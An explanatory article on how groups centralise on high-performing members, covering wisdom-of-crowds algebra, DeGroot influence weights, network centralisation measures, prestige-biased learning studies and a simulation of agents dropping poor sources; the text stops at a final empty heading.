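# Choosing whom to follow: when networks centralise on high performers, and what that does to group estimates

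## What does it mean for a group's estimate to centralise?

A group's estimate has centralised when it appears to come from the whole group but rests largely on what a few members first thought. People who have to judge something uncertain, such as the price of a share or the weight of an animal, often ask what others think, but they rarely weigh every opinion equally. Where past results are visible, many rely more on whoever did well. Choosing whom to learn from by cues of competence, such as past accuracy or popularity, is called selective social learning. When many members of a group do this at once, they can end up relying on the same two or three people.

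A group that centralises loses some of the benefit of having many judges. How much it loses, and what it may gain, depends on where that benefit comes from.

### The wisdom of crowds

The phrase "wisdom of crowds" refers to the finding that the combined estimate of many people is often closer to the truth than a typical individual's estimate. The standard example comes from Galton's *Vox Populi* (1907), which describes a competition at a Plymouth livestock show to guess what a fat ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. Some entrants were butchers and farmers who knew cattle well, while others relied on hearsay and guesswork. The median of the 787 usable entries was 1,207 pounds, and the ox's published weight was 1,198 pounds.

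Both figures contain small errors. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked the original worksheets and found that the median was 1,208 pounds and the ox weighed 1,197. The mean of all the estimates, which Galton gave only after a reader asked for it, matched the ox's weight to the pound. Galton had preferred the median because a majority of voters would reject any other figure as too high or too low. Forecasters have mostly used means, and a group's collective estimate, its single answer, is usually the mean of its members' final estimates.

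One ox is weak evidence for a general rule. The estimates had a standard deviation of about 62 pounds, so even if the crowd had no systematic tendency to guess high or low, the mean of 787 independent guesses would typically miss by about two pounds. The exact hit was therefore partly luck, though a miss of two pounds would still have been impressive. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, objected that many such competitors had training and practice, so the result showed the judgement of experts rather than the public. Galton replied that some 800 entrants were too many to be mostly experts. The dispute cannot be resolved from the cards, but later research returns to the question it raised of whether a crowd's accuracy comes from its size or from its better members.

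### Why averaging works

Errors in opposite directions cancel when people average their estimates. The squared error of the mean is exactly the average squared error of the individual estimates minus the variance of those estimates.

The proof takes a few lines. Let θ be the true value, xᵢ the estimate of member i, and m the mean. Each individual error splits into two parts, xᵢ − θ = (xᵢ − m) + (m − θ). Squaring this and averaging over the members gives the variance of the estimates, plus (m − θ)², plus a cross term. The cross term is zero, because deviations from a mean always sum to zero. Rearranged, the result is

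(m − θ)² = average of (xᵢ − θ)² − average of (xᵢ − m)².

For the ox, the average squared error and the variance were both about 3,830 (62 pounds, squared), so the difference between them was zero. The mean guess was exactly right, although a typical competitor missed by tens of pounds.

The identity separates two properties of a group, bias and dispersion. A member's initial estimate is their judgement before seeing anyone else's. Bias is how far the average initial estimate is from the truth, and dispersion is how widely the initial estimates are spread. Averaging removes the error that comes from dispersion but not the bias. If everyone in the Plymouth crowd had guessed 100 pounds too high, the mean would also have been 100 pounds too high, however many people guessed.

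The identity is plain algebra, so it holds for foolish crowds as well as wise ones. It guarantees that the mean does at least as well, in squared error, as the members do on average, but the best member may do far better than the mean. Making a group more diverse doesn't necessarily improve its estimate, because wilder guesses raise the average individual error along with the variance. Diversity helps when it increases the variance without raising the average individual error.

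The same algebra works when some members count for more than others. Krogh and Vedelsby derived it in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* for neural networks whose outputs are combined using any positive weights that sum to one. The mean, the average error and the variance all become weighted. This version suits centralised groups, whose weights are unequal by definition. Shifting weight towards one member lowers the average error if that member is accurate, but it also usually shrinks the variance that averaging can remove.

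### Where influence weights come from

The competitors in Plymouth each filled in a card, and their estimates were averaged afterwards. In most groups, people talk before they settle on an answer, and they average their estimates as they talk, seldom with equal weights. The statistician Morris DeGroot published the usual model of this process in 1974. In each round, every member replaces her current estimate with a weighted average of her sources' current estimates, usually keeping some weight on her own. The weights add up to one and stay the same from round to round.

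Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, set out what follows. Write Tᵢⱼ for the weight that member i gives to member j. If a chain of attention leads from every member to every other, and at least one person keeps some weight on her own estimate, then all the estimates converge on a single number. That number is a weighted average of the initial estimates. The weight on a member's initial estimate is her influence weight, sᵢ, the share of the final group estimate that traces back to her. The influence weights sum to one and satisfy

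sᵢ = Σⱼ sⱼTⱼᵢ,

which means that a member draws her influence from the people who listen to her, in proportion to their own influence and to the weight they give her.

For example, in a group of three, A puts a weight of 0.8 on her own estimate and 0.1 on each of B's and C's. B and C each put 0.5 on their own estimate and 0.5 on A's. A, B and C start with estimates of 100, 70 and 40.

| Round | A | B | C | Mean |
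|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 100 | 70 | 40 | 70 |
| 1 | 91 | 85 | 70 | 82 |
| 2 | 88.3 | 88 | 80.5 | 85.6 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 88.2 | 84.4 | 86.7 |
| Limit | 87.1 | 87.1 | 87.1 | 87.1 |

For A, the formula for the limit is s = 0.8s + 0.5(1 − s), since B and C together hold the remaining influence. The solution is 5/7, or about 0.71, which leaves about 0.14 each for B and C. The group therefore settles near 87, while the simple mean of the initial estimates is 70. A's view ends up counting five times as much as B's, though no one in the group decided that it should. The ratio results from many small adjustments in which B and C moved a long way towards A while A hardly moved towards them.

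A's influence also depends on how long the group talks. She accounts for 0.60 of the group's mean after one round, and her share climbs towards 0.71 with further rounds. The number of followers makes no difference to her share in this arrangement. Golub and Jackson analyse the same star-shaped network for a group of any size. If a thousand people replaced B and C, and A divided her remaining 0.2 among them, she would still hold 5/7 of the influence. Golub and Jackson's condition for very large groups to reach the truth is therefore that even the most influential member's weight must shrink towards zero as the group grows.

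DeGroot's rule is a crude model of how people think. Its members count the same information again each time it reaches them through a different person, and they never revise how much they trust one another. The second simplification matters more here, because people who can see each other's results do revise their trust. Rewiring, which means dropping one source for another between rounds of judgement, changes the weights Tᵢⱼ. The model can still convert any given pattern of attention into influence weights, but it doesn't explain how the pattern arose.

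### Measuring how centralised a network is

A network's ties are easier to observe than its influence weights. The basic measure is a person's follower count, or in-degree, which is the number of members who use that person as a source. Centralisation describes how unequally followers are distributed, from a network where everyone has the same number to one where everyone follows a single person.

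The sociologist Linton Freeman separated two ideas that earlier writers had often run together. Freeman (1978), in *Centrality in Social Networks*, distinguished the centrality of a position, which belongs to one member, from the centralisation of the network as a whole. *Notes on centrality* gives the recipe for the second. Find the most central member, add up the differences between her score and everyone else's, and divide by the largest sum that a network of that size could produce, which is the sum for a star. With follower counts kᵢ in a group of n people, the star's centre has n − 1 followers and the other n − 1 members have none, so

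centralisation = Σᵢ(k_max − kᵢ) / (n − 1)².

The score runs from 0, when all follower counts are equal, to 1 for the star.

The other common measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. It is the average absolute difference between all pairs of members (including each member paired with herself), divided by twice the mean. It is 0 when all members are equal and approaches 1 when one member of a large group has everything. It works equally well for follower counts and influence weights.

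Two networks can have the same Freeman score but different Gini coefficients. Suppose each person in a group of ten follows three others, which makes thirty ties. In one network, the follower counts are 9, 6, 5, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0. In another, three leaders have 9 followers each, three members have 1 each, and four have none. Freeman's score is 0.74 for both, because once the number of ties is fixed it depends only on the top follower count. The Gini coefficient is 0.47 for the network with one clear leader and 0.64 for the network with three. The maximum Freeman score is also lower when people must follow several sources, and 0.74 is the highest possible when each person in a group of ten follows three. Scores from experiments that allow different numbers of sources are therefore hard to compare directly.

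### Ties and influence can come apart

A centralised pattern of ties does not guarantee concentrated influence. Suppose the three-person group keeps all its ties and only the weights change. A is now easily swayed, keeping 0.2 for herself and giving 0.4 each to B and C, while B and C each keep 0.9 and give A only 0.1. The follower counts and Freeman's score stay the same, but A's influence weight drops from 0.71 to 0.11, and the same initial estimates lead the group to 60 instead of 87.

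A member's long-run influence depends on the weight she receives relative to the weight she gives away, as Golub and Jackson point out. In the original example, B and C each gave A 0.5 and A gave away 0.2. If they gave her only 0.05 and she gave away 0.02, her influence would still be 5/7, though the group would take much longer to settle. A stubborn person can therefore dominate in the long run even if others heed her only slightly.

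Influence can also travel through intermediaries. Golub and Jackson describe people standing in a line, each of whom listens mostly to the person in front. Suppose each person gives a weight of 0.8 to the person in front and 0.2 to the person behind. The first person has nobody in front, so she keeps the 0.8 for herself, and the last has nobody behind, so she keeps the 0.2. The first person then has about three quarters of the influence, even though she has only one follower, fewer than anyone in the middle of the line.

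Data from a real workplace show a milder form of the same gap. The lecture slides *Network Dynamics, pt. I* compute influence weights from a survey of who sought advice from whom among 21 managers of a small manufacturing firm. Manager 18 advised the most people, but manager 21 had the largest weight. The head of the firm advised only six others but still had a substantial weight, partly because those six included managers 18 and 21. Advising someone who consults few other people also adds more weight. The calculation assumes that each manager divides his attention equally among his advisers, and nobody measured how far the managers' opinions actually moved. The weights therefore show that follower counts can mislead about influence, but they don't establish who actually swayed the firm.

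### Two questions about free choice

In all these examples, the ties and weights were given in advance. Golub and Jackson leave open which ways of forming a network would keep influence balanced when people choose how much weight to give each other. A more specific question is whether members who can see one another's records and freely choose their sources will centralise on high performers, the members with a better record of accuracy. They might not, because people may fail to notice who is accurate, prefer their own judgement, or follow someone for being popular. A good record may reflect skill, better information or luck.

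Centralisation can make a group's estimate more or less accurate. Centola reviews the research on crowds in *The network science of collective intelligence* and concludes that groups gain most reliably when their communication networks are less centralised. Golub and Jackson also warn against too much attention to a few opinion leaders, except when those leaders' information outweighs everyone else's. In the three-person group, whether A's influence helps depends on the true value. If the true value is 70, the simple mean is exactly right and A's influence pulls the estimate 17 units away from it. If the true value is 100, the simple mean is off by 30 and A's influence cuts the error to 13. The two estimates are equally accurate when the true value is about 78.6, and A's influence helps for any true value above that.

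## Whom do people choose to learn from?

When group members choose whom to learn from, the effect on the group's estimate depends partly on whether they choose people who know more than they do. Experiments and field studies suggest that they often choose such people, especially when results are easy to see. But they also hold on to their own opinions and give less accurate partners more weight than they should.

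### Why the choice matters

A person who copies a random member of her group can expect to do only as well as the average member. Write xⱼ for the performance of member j and wⱼ for the probability that she copies that member. Her expected performance is

Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ = x̄ + n·cov(w, x),

where x̄ is the group's average performance, n is its size, and cov(w, x) is the covariance, across members, between the chance of attracting the copier and performing well. A random copier gives everyone the same probability, so the covariance is zero and she gets x̄. Suppose five people make 50, 55, 60, 65 and 90 per cent of their judgements correctly. Random copying yields 64 per cent on average, and always copying the best yields 90. Even a loose preference, with a 40 per cent chance of copying the best member and 15 per cent for each of the others, yields 70.5.

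Random copying also leaves the group's mix of habits unchanged, apart from chance changes. Rendell, Fogarty and colleagues (2015), in *Cognitive culture*, define it as acquiring behaviours according to how common they already are, so good and bad methods keep their shares. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers modelled the consequences in a changing environment. Copiers avoid the effort of finding things out, so they do well while they are rare. As they multiply, they increasingly copy each other's outdated habits, until they do no better than those who learn alone.

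Copying is more useful when the people being watched have already done some selecting. NEJM Clinician summarises a computer tournament in which strategies could innovate by trying one of 100 possible behaviours, use a behaviour they already knew for its reward, or observe what another player was using. The top entries observed more than they innovated. Observers saw only behaviours that other players had chosen to reuse, which were probably better than a random pick from the 100.

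Wisdom (2010), in *Incentives, Innovation, and Imitation*, came close to directly comparing blind and informed copying. In the experiment, 234 participants played a puzzle game, alone or in groups of up to nine. Each player assembled a team of creatures from a larger set. Every creature was worth some points, and certain pairs brought hidden bonuses or penalties. Over 24 ten-second rounds, players could see others' teams from the previous round and copy all or part of them. In half the games, they also saw the others' scores.

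Players copied a similar share of their choices from others whether scores were visible (9.1 per cent) or hidden (8.4 per cent). When scores were hidden, they copied someone better than themselves only about 54 per cent of the time, roughly the rate expected by chance. On a scale from 0 for the worst possible team to 1 for the best, players averaged 0.447 with scores visible and 0.394 with scores hidden, while people who played alone averaged 0.356. The advantage over solitary play was therefore about two fifths as large with scores hidden as with scores visible. This probably overstates the benefit of random copying, because players could try out a copied team and return to their own if it did worse. The solitary average is also uncertain, because only 16 people played alone.

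### Rules for when and whom to copy

The biologist Kevin Laland sorted the strategies that humans and other animals use into "when" rules and "who" rules. As Wisdom recounts, many species by default keep doing what works until it stops working. "When" rules then determine when they switch to copying, for example when an individual is uncertain or when trying things out would take a lot of effort or be dangerous. "Who" rules determine whom they copy, which may be the most successful individual, anyone doing better than they are, or the majority.

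Rendell and colleagues reserve the term "conformist bias" for copying the majority in a strict sense, where the probability of adopting a behaviour rises disproportionately with the number of people who show it. If 60 per cent of a village plants early, someone who copies a villager at random plants early with probability 0.6, and a conformist does so with a higher probability, perhaps 0.75. Conformity makes a group more uniform, but it doesn't by itself centralise the group on one person, because conformists draw on many people. Copying the most successful person does centralise the group if people agree on who that is.

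People mix these rules. *Social Learning Strategies in a Networked Group* (Wisdom, Song and Goldstone, 2013) reports that players of the creature game attended to other players' scores, to how popular a creature was, and to how closely another team resembled their own. In an earlier version of the game, with 153 participants and visible scores, Wisdom recorded the source of every choice. Players who copied nearly always copied one person at a time, and in 82.4 per cent of those cases that person had the top score in the group. In a group of nine, a random choice among the others would pick the top scorer about one time in eight. Players copied more in early rounds, when they knew least about the puzzle, which fits the rule of copying when uncertain.

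However, the game made selection unusually easy because it showed a current score beside every solution. The display also reshuffled the players between conditions, so nobody could rely on a neighbour's past performance. Players were choosing good answers rather than people with good records. Outside the laboratory, a learner often has to judge the person, because the quality of the advice becomes clear only later, if at all.

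### Children and accurate informants

Young children already judge people in this way. In the usual procedure, a child watches two informants name familiar objects, such as a ball or a cup, one correctly and the other incorrectly. The informants then give different names for an object the child has never seen, and the experimenter asks the child what it is called. *On the nature of cultural transmission networks* (Henrich and Broesch, 2011) summarises research showing that children of three and four spontaneously keep track of who labels objects correctly and who knows what tools are for. They prefer to imitate the more competent person, even after a week's delay, and they take the word of a previously accurate child over that of an inaccurate adult.

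Children are less discerning in some other tasks. *Prestige-biased social learning* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2019) describes an experiment by Maciej Chudek and colleagues in which children aged two to seven watched two women try to get stickers out of a puzzle box. One woman reported getting five stickers and the other none, yet the children copied both women's pointless steps equally often. In a similar study, five-year-olds copied their head teacher's pointless steps more than those of lower-ranked people, but the head teacher was also familiar to them and had authority over them. Children are probably more discerning when learning words because a child who knows the word "ball" can catch an informant's mistake at once, whereas the puzzle box gave the children no way to check which steps mattered.

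### Prestige as payment for access

Adults often lack that check too. A hunter of large, scattered game may come home with nothing for reasons unrelated to skill, so a learner would have to watch many hunts to tell a good hunter from a lucky one. Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White proposed in 2001 that people solve this problem through prestige. In Jiménez and Mesoudi's account of the theory, learners want to be near skilled people because a complex skill has many parts and takes time to learn. In return for access, they offer respect, help and exemption from some social duties. Other learners can then use this treatment as a sign of skill instead of assessing performance themselves.

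Henrich and Gil-White distinguish prestige, where people defer freely, from dominance, where they defer out of fear. Because people are free to withhold deference from the prestigious, it can carry information about skill and is harder to fake than confidence, dress or a title. *Acculturation and market integration are associated with greater trust among Tanzanian Maasai* adds a statistical reason to rely on prestige: a reputation averages over many performances, so it should contain less noise than one learner's observations. Jiménez and Mesoudi argue that if many people defer to the same expert, each gets little of the expert's time, and deferring may not be worthwhile.

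The theory depends on prestige tracking skill, and the evidence for that is uneven. The review cites a survey of more than 1,000 ethnographic texts on leadership in 60 cultures, which found the expected association. Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, men with a high reputation as hunters did better in tests of archery, bow strength and knowledge of animal calls, but not in tests of eyesight. A study of the Tsimane in the Bolivian Amazon found no link between being named an important man and knowing which of 15 plants were medicinal. That result is hard to interpret, since 72 per cent of nominations went to people with formal positions. The researchers also treated the most common answer about each plant as correct, though it may have been wrong.

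People sometimes follow prestige even when it carries no information. In an experiment by Curtis Atkisson and colleagues that the review describes, participants designed virtual arrowheads over three hunting seasons. Throughout, they could see how long others had looked at each of four designs, and in the third season they could also see each design's score. Looking time was unrelated to success, yet participants favoured the designs viewed longest in the first two seasons, and in the third they relied on looking time about as much as on the scores. Jiménez and Mesoudi point out that two seasons without scores may have trained participants to depend on the only cue they had, and no replication had tested that possibility when they wrote.

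In other tasks, prestige has had little or no effect. People liked quotations equally well whether researchers attributed them to Vincent van Gogh or to a made-up person. *Prestige does not affect the cultural transmission of novel controversial arguments* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2020) also reports a null result. However, *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives* (Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues, 2021) reports that a prestigious regional accent affected how people passed on a creation story, as did the story's content. Participants in these tasks had little to gain from finding an expert, and anyone can judge whether they like a quotation. The results are therefore stronger evidence against a general habit of deferring to prestigious people than against the theory's central claim, which concerns skills that are hard to judge. *Human prestige psychology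 can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* (Morgan, Watson and colleagues, 2026) supports that claim, reporting that participants relied less on prestige when they had better information about accuracy.

### Asking for advice in three Fijian villages

Henrich and Broesch tested whether these preferences shape advice networks outside the laboratory. They worked in three villages on Yasawa Island in Fiji, where people lived mainly by fishing and gardening and had little access to outside sources on traditional skills. In 2006 interviewers asked villagers who were the best fishers and yam growers, and who knew most about fishing, yams and medicinal plants. Two years later they asked villagers whom they would ask about each subject. The delay makes it unlikely that people were repeating their earlier answers. Villagers could name as many advisers as they liked, and named from zero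 to five.

The main analysis covers 65 people in two neighbouring villages, Teci and Dalomo, which gives 65 × 64 = 4,160 possible ties. The model estimates how much each characteristic multiplies the odds that one villager would name another as an adviser. It adjusts for age, sex, kinship, schooling and living in the same village or household.

| Advice about | Reputation in the same skill | Reputation in another skill |
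|---|---|---|
| Fishing | Best spear fisher: 9.9; best line fisher: 2.2 | Best yam grower: 2.2 |
| Yams | Best yam grower: 7.3; most knowledge of yams: 2.2 | Best spear fisher: 2.4 |
| Medicinal plants | Most knowledge of plants: 25 | Best yam grower: 2.5 |

Reputation in the relevant skill was by far the strongest predictor of who attracted followers. Where success was visible, as with a big fish or a big yam, a reputation for success mattered more than one for knowledge. Living in the same village made the odds of being chosen about two to three times higher, while formal schooling sharply lowered them. In the model for fishing, the odds for someone with ten years of school were about a thirtieth of those for someone with none.

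The networks were moderately centralised. Scores ranged from 16 per cent, for yams in all three villages, to 41 per cent, for medicinal plants in Teci and Dalomo. By Freeman's formula, a score of 41 per cent among 65 people would mean that between 26 and 31 of the other 64 named the most popular adviser. The 16 per cent score understates local agreement, because people in the third village, Bukama, almost never sought advice outside their own community, so no adviser could draw followers from all three villages.

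Villagers also seem to have known who was good, at least at fishing. The researchers weighed more than 1,700 fish over six years, and the villagers' collective ranking of the best fishers correlated 0.84 with measured efficiency. Jiménez and Mesoudi object that the study relies on perceived rather than actual success. That objection still holds for yams and medicinal plants, where nobody measured skill, but not for fishing. The 0.84 correlation is for a ranking that pools everyone's nominations, and a single villager's opinion may be much less accurate.

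The interviews recorded whom people would ask, but not whether they did ask or followed the advice. But a second field study had a similar result. In *Prestige and homophily predict network structure for social learning*, Bond and Gaoue (2020) found that prestige and homophily, the tendency to choose people like oneself, both shaped who learned about medicinal plants from whom.

### Does prestige carry over from one skill to another?

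The right-hand column of the table shows some carry-over between skills. A reputation for growing yams more than doubled the odds that villagers would seek someone's advice on fishing, even after adjusting for that person's reputation as a fisher. The effect is about as large as that of being a top line fisher, but far smaller than that of being a top spear fisher.

Henrich and Gil-White expected prestige to carry over somewhat from one field to another, because learners can't tell which of an expert's habits cause the success. A novice who doesn't know whether a hunter owes his results to his bow, his tracking or his sleep may do well to copy everything, even if that sometimes includes a useless charm. Another reason, Jiménez and Mesoudi suggest, is that traits such as intelligence and perseverance may help a person in many fields. If so, a good yam grower would be a better choice to learn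 fishing from than a stranger with no reputation.

The only experiment the review cites as a direct test found no carry-over from one domain to another. Chudek and colleagues showed three- and four-year-olds two adults, one of whom attracted more attention from bystanders. The children came to share that adult's preferences, but those who had seen her choose only foods followed her on food and not on artefacts, and vice versa. Among the Tsimane, good hunters earned respect, but hunting skill did not give them more influence over disputes at community meetings, whereas schooling and fluent Spanish did. Carry-over seems real but modest, and a group that follows its best performer in one task will not necessarily defer to that person in the next.

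### Holding on to one's own opinion

Choosing a good source is only half of learning from others, since the learner also has to move towards it. Psychologists measure this with the weight of advice,

weight = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

Someone who first estimates 70, hears an adviser say 100 and settles on 79 has given the advice a weight of 0.3. If the two people are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated and unbiased, the best weight is 0.5. In experiments, people usually give advice a weight well under that, a pattern that Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger called egocentric discounting. A common explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's.

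Players in the creature game also kept about 74 per cent of their team from one round to the next and took only about 10 per cent from others, according to Wisdom. This is a weaker case of discounting, because a player who changed a working team risked losing points.

Discounting others' estimates slows centralisation but does not necessarily prevent it. If everyone in the group of three cut the weight they gave others to a tenth of its original value, A's long-run influence would not change, but after one round she would account for only 0.36 of the group's mean instead of 0.60. A group that talks briefly may therefore stay close to equal even when everyone agrees on who is best.

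### Giving everyone an equal say

In *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*, Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015) tested pairs of people in Denmark, Iran and China. They found that partners gave each other's opinions nearly equal weight, whatever the real difference in their ability. Discounting others' opinions would do less harm if the best members did it most, but this result is closer to the opposite.

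*Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (Medical Xpress, 2015), the university's account, reports that in each of 256 trials, the two members of a pair separately judged which of two brief displays contained a faint target, and stated their confidence. If they disagreed, one of them, picked at random, decided for both. The better member was right in about 70 per cent of disagreements but deferred more than 40 per cent of the time. The weaker member was right in about 30 per cent but deferred only about half the time. These rates mean that the better member's view prevailed in roughly 55 per cent of disagreements.

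Giving way 30 per cent of the time is the right choice for the better member only if she can tell, from her partner's confidence or her own doubts, when he is right. If she could not tell, she would do best never to give way. Medical Xpress treats 30 per cent as the logical choice, but Mahmoodi and colleagues used a more careful benchmark, the optimal weight on each partner's opinion. The pairs fell short of both.

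The bias persisted when people received explicit feedback on each member's accuracy, when they were paid for correct joint decisions, and when the experimenters secretly made the task harder for the weaker member. The researchers suggest that people want to share responsibility for mistakes or avoid excluding a partner. Matching confidence may add to the problem. *Making better decisions in groups* notes that members of small groups come to express similar levels of confidence, which hides differences in ability. The harm depends on how much the partners differ in ability. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes earlier experiments in which pairs of similar ability were more accurate than their better member, while pairs with a large gap were not.

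These results seem to conflict with those from the creature game, where players tended to copy the top scorer. But the 98 participants here, all men, worked in fixed pairs and could not swap a weak partner for a stronger one, a difference that matters for networks. Overruling a partner several times an hour may also feel rude, whereas copying a stranger's team on a screen offends no one. People may therefore be more selective in choosing sources than in weighing the sources they already have.

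### Norms against standing out

Some societies discourage the deference that Henrich and Gil-White describe. The anthropologist Richard Lee, who began living with the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari in the 1960s, reported that a successful hunter was supposed to play down his kill. His companions would complain about having to carry such a miserable heap of bones, even when the animal was large and fat. People told Lee they did this to keep young hunters from becoming arrogant and thinking of themselves as chiefs. The meat also often belonged to whoever had supplied the arrow, so a skilled hunter did not always get to hand it out.

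Such levelling norms limit what a good hunter can gain from his reputation, but they don't necessarily stop others from knowing who hunts well. Morgan and colleagues describe both the Ju/'hoansi and the Hadza as markedly egalitarian, yet Hadza villagers' rankings of hunters from photographs matched several tests of skill. Henrich and Gil-White cite Lee's own fieldwork as evidence that skill brings prestige. The norms probably reduce public deference to good hunters more than they reduce people's knowledge of who those hunters are. A newcomer who can't see anyone receiving deference has to watch the hunters or ask others who is skilled.

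### How strong and how accurate is the selection?

How strong selection appears depends on whether one measures whom people copy or how much they copy. Players in the creature game were highly selective about whom they copied, but they copied little in any one round. At about 10 per cent per round, copying would still replace each place on a player's team about twice over a 24-round game, mostly with choices from whoever was leading at the time. People can therefore be very selective about whom they follow while giving little weight to what others do, and influence then concentrates slowly. How concentrated it becomes will depend on the number of rounds and on whether the same person stays in the lead.

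How accurately people choose skilled sources depends mostly on how visible performance is. Everyone can see what Fijian fishers catch over many years, but few settings offer such good evidence. Where the evidence is poor, people rely on age, confidence or how much attention others pay to someone, as the arrowhead designers did. They can still converge on a few sources when those cues have little to do with skill, so a high follower count is better evidence that people agree about someone than that they are right about that person's skill.

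## How does dropping poor sources produce a few widely followed ones?

A group can centralise on its best members even if nobody knows who they are. People only need to keep sources who do well and replace those who do badly, because good sources then keep their followers for longer. Ito, Ohtsuki and Sasaki (2018) simulated this process in *Emergence of opinion leaders in reference networks* and worked out why small differences in skill lead to large differences in follower counts.

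### The model

The simulation starts by giving each of 100 agents five sources at random. An agent's ability is the probability that it answers a yes-or-no question correctly on its own. Abilities rise in even steps from 0.5, no better than a coin toss, to just under 0.75. Ito and colleagues give the example of financial analysts who forecast whether a company's earnings will rise, can read each other's earlier forecasts, and find out at the end of the quarter who was right.

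In each round, all the agents answer the same question, one after another in random order. An agent first forms its own view. It then adds the answers of any of its sources who have already spoken and states the majority view, tossing a coin if there is a tie. Once everyone has answered, the agents learn the truth and update their record of each source:

y(t) = (1 − α) y(t − 1) + α I(t),

where I(t) is 1 if the source was right and 0 if it was wrong. Ito and colleagues mostly set α to 0.1, so the latest answer makes up a tenth of the record. A new source starts with a record of 0.625, about the average ability. If a source's record falls below a threshold, the agent drops that source and picks a replacement at random. All agents share the same threshold, which ranges from 0.5 (lenient) to just under 0.625 (strict).

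At a threshold of 0.6, a new source is dropped if it gets its first question wrong, because its record falls to 0.5625. At 0.55 it is dropped after two initial errors in a row, and at 0.5 after three. Correct answers raise a source's record, so one with a nearly perfect record can make four errors in a row without being dropped, even at 0.6.

Ito and colleagues ran the simulation 500 times for each threshold, with 20,000 rounds per run. Most agents started with close to five followers. By the end, follower counts were roughly exponentially distributed, and a few agents, mostly those with the highest ability, had far more than five.

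### From ability to followers

Ability first affects performance, which is how often an agent's stated answer is correct after it has consulted its sources. Suppose two of an agent's sources have already spoken and each is right 65 per cent of the time, independently of the other. Both are right with probability 0.4225, and the agent then gives the correct answer whatever it thought itself. They disagree with probability 0.455, and the agent's own view then decides. An agent with ability p therefore has a performance of

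0.4225 + 0.455p.

This relationship is linear, as Ito and colleagues also found in the full model. Consulting others also narrows the gap between agents. In the example, abilities of 0.5 and 0.75 lead to performances of about 0.65 and 0.76.

The gap then widens again, because the time a follower stays with a source rises roughly exponentially with the source's performance. Each extra percentage point multiplies the expected stay by about the same factor. Followers usually leave a source when it makes several errors close together, and such clusters become much rarer as the error rate falls.

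Follower counts are then proportional to the length of stay. Replacement is random, so every agent gains new followers at the same average rate. If an agent gains one follower every ten rounds and each stays for 50 rounds, it will have about five at any time. If each stays for 200 rounds, it will have about 20. With N agents who have M sources each, and an average stay of Tᵢ with agent i, the expected follower count is

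kᵢ = NM · Tᵢ / Σⱼ Tⱼ.

The argument is circular, because an agent's performance depends on how good its sources are, which depends on who has the followers. Ito and colleagues therefore started with equal follower counts, calculated the resulting performances, stays and new follower counts, and repeated the calculation until the numbers stopped changing. The solution closely matched the simulations.

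### Why patience concentrates followers

In the simulations, strict agents ended up with sources of lower average ability than lenient agents did. Lenient thresholds also produced more accurate answers and a higher Gini coefficient for follower counts.

A simpler rule shows why. Suppose half of all potential sources are right 60 per cent of the time and the other half 70 per cent, and that people drop a source after r errors in a row. Let q be the source's error rate and E(r) its expected stay. To reach r errors in a row, a source must first reach r − 1 and then answer once more. With probability q it errs again and loses the follower, and otherwise the count returns to zero. This gives

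E(r) = (E(r − 1) + 1) / q, with E(0) = 0.

The table's last two columns show what share of all ties would go to the better sources if people started with random sources and replaced them at random.

| Errors in a row before dropping | Stay with 60% source (rounds) | Stay with 70% source (rounds) | Ratio of stays | Share of ties to 70% sources after 10 rounds | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
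| 1 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 57% | 57% |
| 2 | 8.8 | 14.4 | 1.7 | 58% | 62% |
| 3 | 24.4 | 51.5 | 2.1 | 54% | 68% |

People who leave a source after one error drop poor sources quickly, but they also lose good ones that were merely unlucky, and a random replacement is only average. More patient people keep poor sources for longer, but they keep good ones for much longer still. Ito and colleagues explain their result in the same way. Changing α has a similar effect. When the latest answer counts for more, records become noisier and followers concentrate less on able agents.

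In *The Two-Armed-Bandit Problem With Time-Invariant Finite Memory*, Cover and Hellman (1970) proved a limit on how often a player can use the better of two coins without knowing in advance which is better, when the player's memory has only a fixed number of states. If the coins stand for sources that are right 60 and 70 per cent of the time, the player can use the better source at most 57 per cent of the time with two states and 81 per cent with six. Leaving a source after three errors in a row takes six states, because the player must remember which source is in use and whether it has just made zero, one or two consecutive errors. A player who follows that rule uses the better source only 68 per cent of the time. More memory therefore allows better selection, but counting consecutive errors is not the best way to use it.

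A lenient rule takes many rounds to outperform a strict one. In the table, the three-error rule does best in the long run but worst after ten rounds, when most people still have the sources they started with. Ito and colleagues found the same trade-off between speed and accuracy. Widely followed agents emerged sooner under strict thresholds, but followers eventually concentrated more under lenient ones. Few real groups make close to 20,000 judgements together. The creature game lasted 24 rounds, and a fairly strict rule may work better over such a short period.

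Ito and colleagues suggest testing the prediction by asking people to forecast an election. They would compare users of a social network, who can switch sources easily, with employees of a close-knit company, who cannot. But the two groups would differ in many other ways, so an experiment that varied only the ease of switching would be more convincing.

### Higher average accuracy, larger swings

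Agents in the simulations were about 62 per cent accurate on average when they judged alone. Random sources raised their accuracy, most of all for the weakest agents. Rewiring then raised it further, by a similar amount for every agent.

The share of agents who were right also varied from one question to the next, least when agents judged alone and most in the rewired networks, especially those with lenient thresholds. Even able agents are sometimes wrong, and when a widely followed one is wrong, many others are too. In an extreme case, 100 people who are each right 70 per cent of the time all copy one person who is right 75 per cent of the time. Before copying, about 70 are right on a typical question, give or take five. Afterwards the average is 75, but on any one question either all are right or none are.

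Whether this is an improvement depends on how the group uses its answers. Ito and colleagues measured how many agents were right, which matters most if each agent acts on its own answer, as an investor might. A group that votes needs only a majority of its agents to be right. Given the agents' abilities in the model, a vote among 100 who judged alone would be correct more than 99 per cent of the time. Rewiring could hardly improve on that, and the larger swings could make the majority wrong more often.

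### Rewarding success instead of punishing failure

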